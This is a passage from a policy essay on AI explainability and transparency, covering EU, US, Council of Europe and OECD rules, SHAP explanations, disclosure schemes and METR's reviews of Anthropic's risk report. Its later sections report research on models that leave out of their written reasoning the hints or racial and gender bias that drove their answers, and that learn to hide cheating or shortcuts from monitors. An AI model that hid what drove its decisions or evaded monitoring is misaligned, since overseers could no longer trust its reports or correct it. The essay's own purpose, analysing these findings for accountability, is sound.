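Article 22's largest limit is that it covers only decisions a machine makes alone. The Court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. But if a bank clerk really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the duty to explain the logic becomes uncertain.

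### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for cases like the clerk's, where a person decides with a machine's help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone can ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most systems in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, notes that tools for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

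The deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". That wording doesn't mention the person's data, so a bank might comply by telling the applicant that its clerk had consulted a score and that her debt was too high. BEUC wants the wording read more broadly, so that the explanation includes the specific data used. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and to give reasons whenever they refuse a request.

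Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an opinion arguing that the GDPR may therefore limit Article 86's practical effect.

The start date of Article 86 is also not entirely clear. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the AI Omnibus did not postpone its chapter. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. For Annex III systems, those rules now start on 2 December 2027.

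However, under the Omnibus text (Council of the EU, 2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this would stop the applicant from using Article 86 today, because her bank's system predates December 2027. A bank that never significantly changed its system's design could avoid the duty indefinitely. A court might prefer a reading that gives the August 2026 date some effect, but until one does, the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

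If the bank ignores her, she can complain to a market surveillance authority, provided her country has appointed one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that several member states had not yet done so.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they use AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

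Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the threshold. Suppose those people averaged 44 points for income, 31 for payment history and −5 for debt. The applicant is one point above them on income, one below on payment history and ten below on debt, so debt comes first. This solves the problem with "main factors" because it ranks factors by how far she fell below that group on each, rather than by how much each contributed to her total.

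The notice may still be terse, because the commentary lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against her. She might be told only "existing debt". Under a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the refusal relied on a credit agency's report, the lender must name the agency and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute its accuracy. The agency must then investigate, usually within 30 days. She would find the repaid car loan in the report and could have it corrected. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider, so she may have to apply again.

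### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI, a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, links explanation to challenge more closely than Principle 1.3 does. Article 14 requires governments to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. When a system can significantly affect those rights, people should get enough information to contest decisions that it made or substantially informed, and they must have an effective way to complain to the authorities. The phrase "substantially informed" would cover a decision by a bank clerk who follows an AI system's score, which the GDPR may not. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and a softer duty to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with AI.

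The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications, at least three from its own member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The EU also declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty is unlikely to give the loan applicant a new right.

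### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

The bank's scorecard needs no separate explanation, because anyone who can add can follow the whole calculation. Many lenders use models that combine hundreds of decision trees, or neural networks with a vast number of internal settings. Nobody can tell why an applicant was refused by looking at these models, so the lender runs a second program to estimate the reasons.

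A common method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It starts from an average prediction, adds the applicant's factors one at a time and records how much each addition changes the prediction. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages these changes over all possible orders. For the scorecard, each factor's contribution is her points on that factor minus the average applicant's points.

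When factors interact, an explanation that is correct as an average can mislead people about what to contest or change. Suppose an opaque model deducts 10 points only from people who have both large debts and an irregular income. The method starts from someone with neither, adds the two factors in each order, and assigns the whole deduction to whichever comes second, so each factor gets 5 points on average. An applicant with both would naturally conclude that clearing her debts would gain her 5 points, but it would gain her all 10.

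A lender can also manipulate these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial cases that explanation programs use to test them. One model judged loan customers by gender, yet the explanations often pointed to a harmless factor. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a company in a dispute can manipulate explanations more simply, by choosing among methods and settings that give different answers. A rejected loan applicant faces this problem because the bank that refused her also chooses the explanation.

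### Whether explainability costs accuracy

The OECD warns that explainability may reduce accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a general trade-off between the two a myth. She adds that an explanation computed afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary.

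One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. Rudin and Radin's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) gives another example, a competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to explain opaque models of home loans. Rudin's team found that neural networks and simpler methods differed in accuracy by less than 1%, and submitted a readable model instead.

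Later evidence mostly supports her for data in tables, such as loan files. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared opaque models on 20 datasets with models that, like the scorecard, add up a separate contribution from each factor, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. However, opaque models may be regaining an advantage on small tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented a neural network that outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The OECD's position is stronger for images and language, since no readable model performs nearly as well as a modern chatbot.

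A bank that wants to use an opaque model for loans should have to show how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one. Even a small loss can be expensive over a million loans, so the readable model will not always be the better choice. It may not help the applicant much either. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), found that some opaque models, when accompanied by explanations, were as easy for people to understand as supposedly readable ones.

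Under point iii, AI actors should explain outputs "where feasible", but the Recommendation doesn't say when feasibility should be judged. If a bank judges it when refusing a loan, it can use its choice of an opaque model as an excuse for not explaining the refusal. If it has to judge feasibility when it chooses the model, it has that excuse only if no interpretable model would have been adequate. The second reading is better because the first would reward banks for buying systems they can't explain.

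The qualification "consistent with the state of art" sets a standard that rises as explanation methods improve, but it sets no minimum. If no known method can explain a system faithfully, the principle may require no explanation. The law is stricter. The CJEU described a procedure for trade secrets but none for models too complicated to explain, and Regulation B contains no exception for such models.

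### Written reasoning in language models

Language models can write out reasons for their decisions. A bank could give one an applicant's file and receive a decision with a fluent paragraph of justification. That paragraph may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what drove the decision.

Researchers often test this by slipping a hint into a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a test closer to the loan example. The researchers gave models realistic job applications that differed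 only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. These signs affected whom the models chose to interview, but the written reasoning showed no trace of the bias.

The evidence is better for hard problems. The evaluation group METR reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing, models almost always revealed it. This does little to help the loan applicant, because a model can weigh three facts about her without writing anything down, so its written reasoning can easily leave out the one that mattered.

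Training can make a model's explanations less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already found, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. A bank that trained a model until its explanations satisfied the complaints department would run the same risk, because the explanations could improve without any change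 in the decisions.

Written reasoning alone is therefore weak evidence of the procedure "actually applied", which is what the Court requires a company to describe. The bank could learn more by changing the debt from €15,000 to €5,000, leaving the rest of the file alone, and running the model several times, since its answers may vary. If the refusals turned into approvals, the bank would have good evidence that debt decided the case. The applicant would still need to see the €15,000 figure to know that it was wrong.

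## Publishing what AI systems can and cannot do

The loan applicant needed facts about her own case after a decision went against her, but point i of Principle 1.3 applies much earlier. Under this point, AI actors should foster a general understanding of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations", a phrase the Council added in 2024. The text names no audience, so the natural reading is that AI actors owe this information to the public, including people not yet affected by any AI output.

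Suppose a father is deciding whether to ask a chatbot how much of a medicine to give his child. He needs to know how often the chatbot gets doses wrong and whether it makes more errors for small children. A notice that he is dealing with a chatbot would not help, because he already knows that, and there is no output yet to explain or challenge. The developer may have measured these error rates, but whether he can find the results depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish.

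### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD runs an international scheme for publishing information of this kind. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original version had 39 questions under seven headings. One heading, which is close to point i, covers whether organisations publish clear documentation of their systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of use.

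By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, some of them by the same organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all reported, and so have the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Chinese developers are not eligible, because an organisation must be based in an OECD member, another Adherent or a member of the Global Partnership on AI. Meta and xAI are eligible but are not on the list. The OECD (2026) says that more than 50 organisations pledged to use a simpler version of the framework when it launched in May 2026. Two of them, Amazon and Mistral, had not used it by the end of November.

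The OECD analysed the first 20 submissions in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes more advanced risk evaluation at the larger technology firms. Companies with consumer products published model or system cards, which describe a system's uses, tests and weaknesses. Those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public cannot read. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it might penalise honesty. This is a fair concern for companies that admit their failures, but companies with little to report would also oppose a ranking.

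Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that a reporting organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD may delist an organisation that gave false information or acted against its own report, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem first.

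Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports from 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and found most answers high-level and hard to verify. This was partly because many of the questions were about whether an organisation did something, not how it did it. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Only one of the 24 reports focused on particular models.

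The new version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can at least count practices, though these are still self-reported. In *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, the OECD reported that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of them described specific practices for identifying agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the tools, data and connected systems around the model as well as the model itself.

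### Legal duties in the EU and California

Companies have less choice under the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The table compares who receives the information under each law and under the Hiroshima framework.

| Scheme | The public | Business customers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework (voluntary) | The full report | Nothing separate | Nothing separate |
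| AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of the training content | Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Technical documentation, on request |
| California's SB 53 | A risk framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Nothing separate | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents |

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Like point i, it uses the phrase "capabilities and limitations", but the provider owes that information to companies that build the model into their own products. For the public, the provider publishes a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's template, it describes the main datasets and names the web domains from which it took the most text or images. This may help a newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its articles,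 but a father can't use it to judge how well a chatbot handles medicine doses.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models must publish the training summary, but they are exempt from the duties to regulators and business customers unless their models pose systemic risks. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the authorities, which do not have to publish the reports.

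A company that has prepared documents for the EU could reuse much of the material in a public report. *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's website, cites a comparison by the French safety organisation CeSIA, which found that 80% of the questions in the new Hiroshima framework refer to requirements that the EU regime also covers. Informing the public may therefore take little extra work. The larger obstacle is that a company might not want to publish what it tells a regulator in confidence.

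California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires more public disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

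In SB 53, "catastrophic" covers only certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A chatbot that gives parents wrong doses one at a time would not qualify, however many parents it misled. So neither law requires the developer to publish the error rate the father wants, although California would require a covered developer to state the model's intended uses.

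### The OECD's guidance for companies

The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance is more demanding. It lists a system's capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" among the information that companies should make public. Companies should also publish details of their risk evaluations and incidents, and meaningful information about every significant new release that many people may use. They should present all this clearly and adapt it to different audiences. A developer that followed the guidance would tell parents whether to rely on its chatbot for medicine doses.

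The guidance is not binding, and companies can adapt these items, which the OECD offers as practical examples. Companies should also have "due regard for commercial confidentiality, competition law, and other competitive or security concerns". In a note, the OECD says that a company need not disclose information that may endanger its competitive position, unless investors need it to make informed decisions and to avoid being misled. There is no equivalent exception for users. This is a strange priority in guidance on responsible AI, because a parent who is misled about a chatbot may harm a child, which is worse than an investor losing money.

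In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, makes a different complaint, that the guidance does not identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. It does welcome the practical steps for dealing with harm.

### Registers of government algorithms

People cannot switch tax authorities the way they can stop using a chatbot they distrust, which strengthens the case for telling them which algorithms a government uses. Several governments and cities do this through public registers. The OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) also found registers run by universities and civil society organisations.

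Britain's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government organisations must publish a record for each tool within its scope, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Each record starts with a plain summary for the public, followed by more detail for experts. The standard includes steps for protecting sensitive information. The UK government's guidance defines an algorithmic tool broadly, as a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to support or solve a specific problem.

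The UK government had published 125 records by about April 2026, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. It had also met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments, and outsiders cannot tell how many tools the departments failed to identify. Even so, a record can help someone who would otherwise not know a tool existed, such as a journalist or a person whose benefits claim was rejected.

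Requiring publication does not guarantee that people will find or understand the information. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported that many departments and agencies had published statements that were hard to find or not very informative (*Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

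### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known comparison of AI companies' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The researchers score companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about building a model, how it works and how people use it. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven sent in their own information and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers assessed models that developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

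*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. The range of scores is more informative. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies and may risk less by disclosing than a developer of popular chatbots would.

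Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. This seems to conflict with the OECD's finding that such companies disclose information mainly in contracts. But the index included only four such companies, so IBM's score could account for much of the difference. The OECD's sample also included consultancies and telecoms firms.

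The index is a good measure of how many subjects a company is willing to discuss. However, many of its indicators concern matters such as training data and computing power, which would not help an ordinary user judge an answer, so it is a poor measure of point i. A score based on public documents also cannot show whether a company left out the most worrying evidence, because checking that requires access to what the company withheld.

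### What Anthropic withheld from its risk report

The evaluation group METR was able to do this with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with redactions. The report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It is detailed by industry standards. Anthropic describes how it monitors models used inside the company and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

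Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that conclusion for METR using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version could have formed too favourable a view.

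This does not show that Anthropic withheld the examples to look better. An account of how a model got past a monitor could help an attacker do the same, and future models might learn from it if it entered their training data. Protecting trade secrets is a less convincing reason here, because a rival gains little from an example of failed monitoring unless it also reveals how the monitor works or what an unreleased model can do.

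Security can justify withholding details, but it doesn't justify leaving readers with a false impression. Anthropic could keep an example secret and still tell readers that the missing evidence makes its monitoring look worse. California's law partly addresses this problem. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the character of what they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow. They don't have to disclose whether the removed material would make a reader more worried.

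An outside reviewer can supply that information if the terms of the review allow it. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though METR reports that Anthropic did neither. The terms were less restrictive for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also received extensive non-public data beyond the report. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

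The extra data matter because a reviewer who sees only a company's own report depends on the company's choice of evidence. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version but not what it had left out of both versions.
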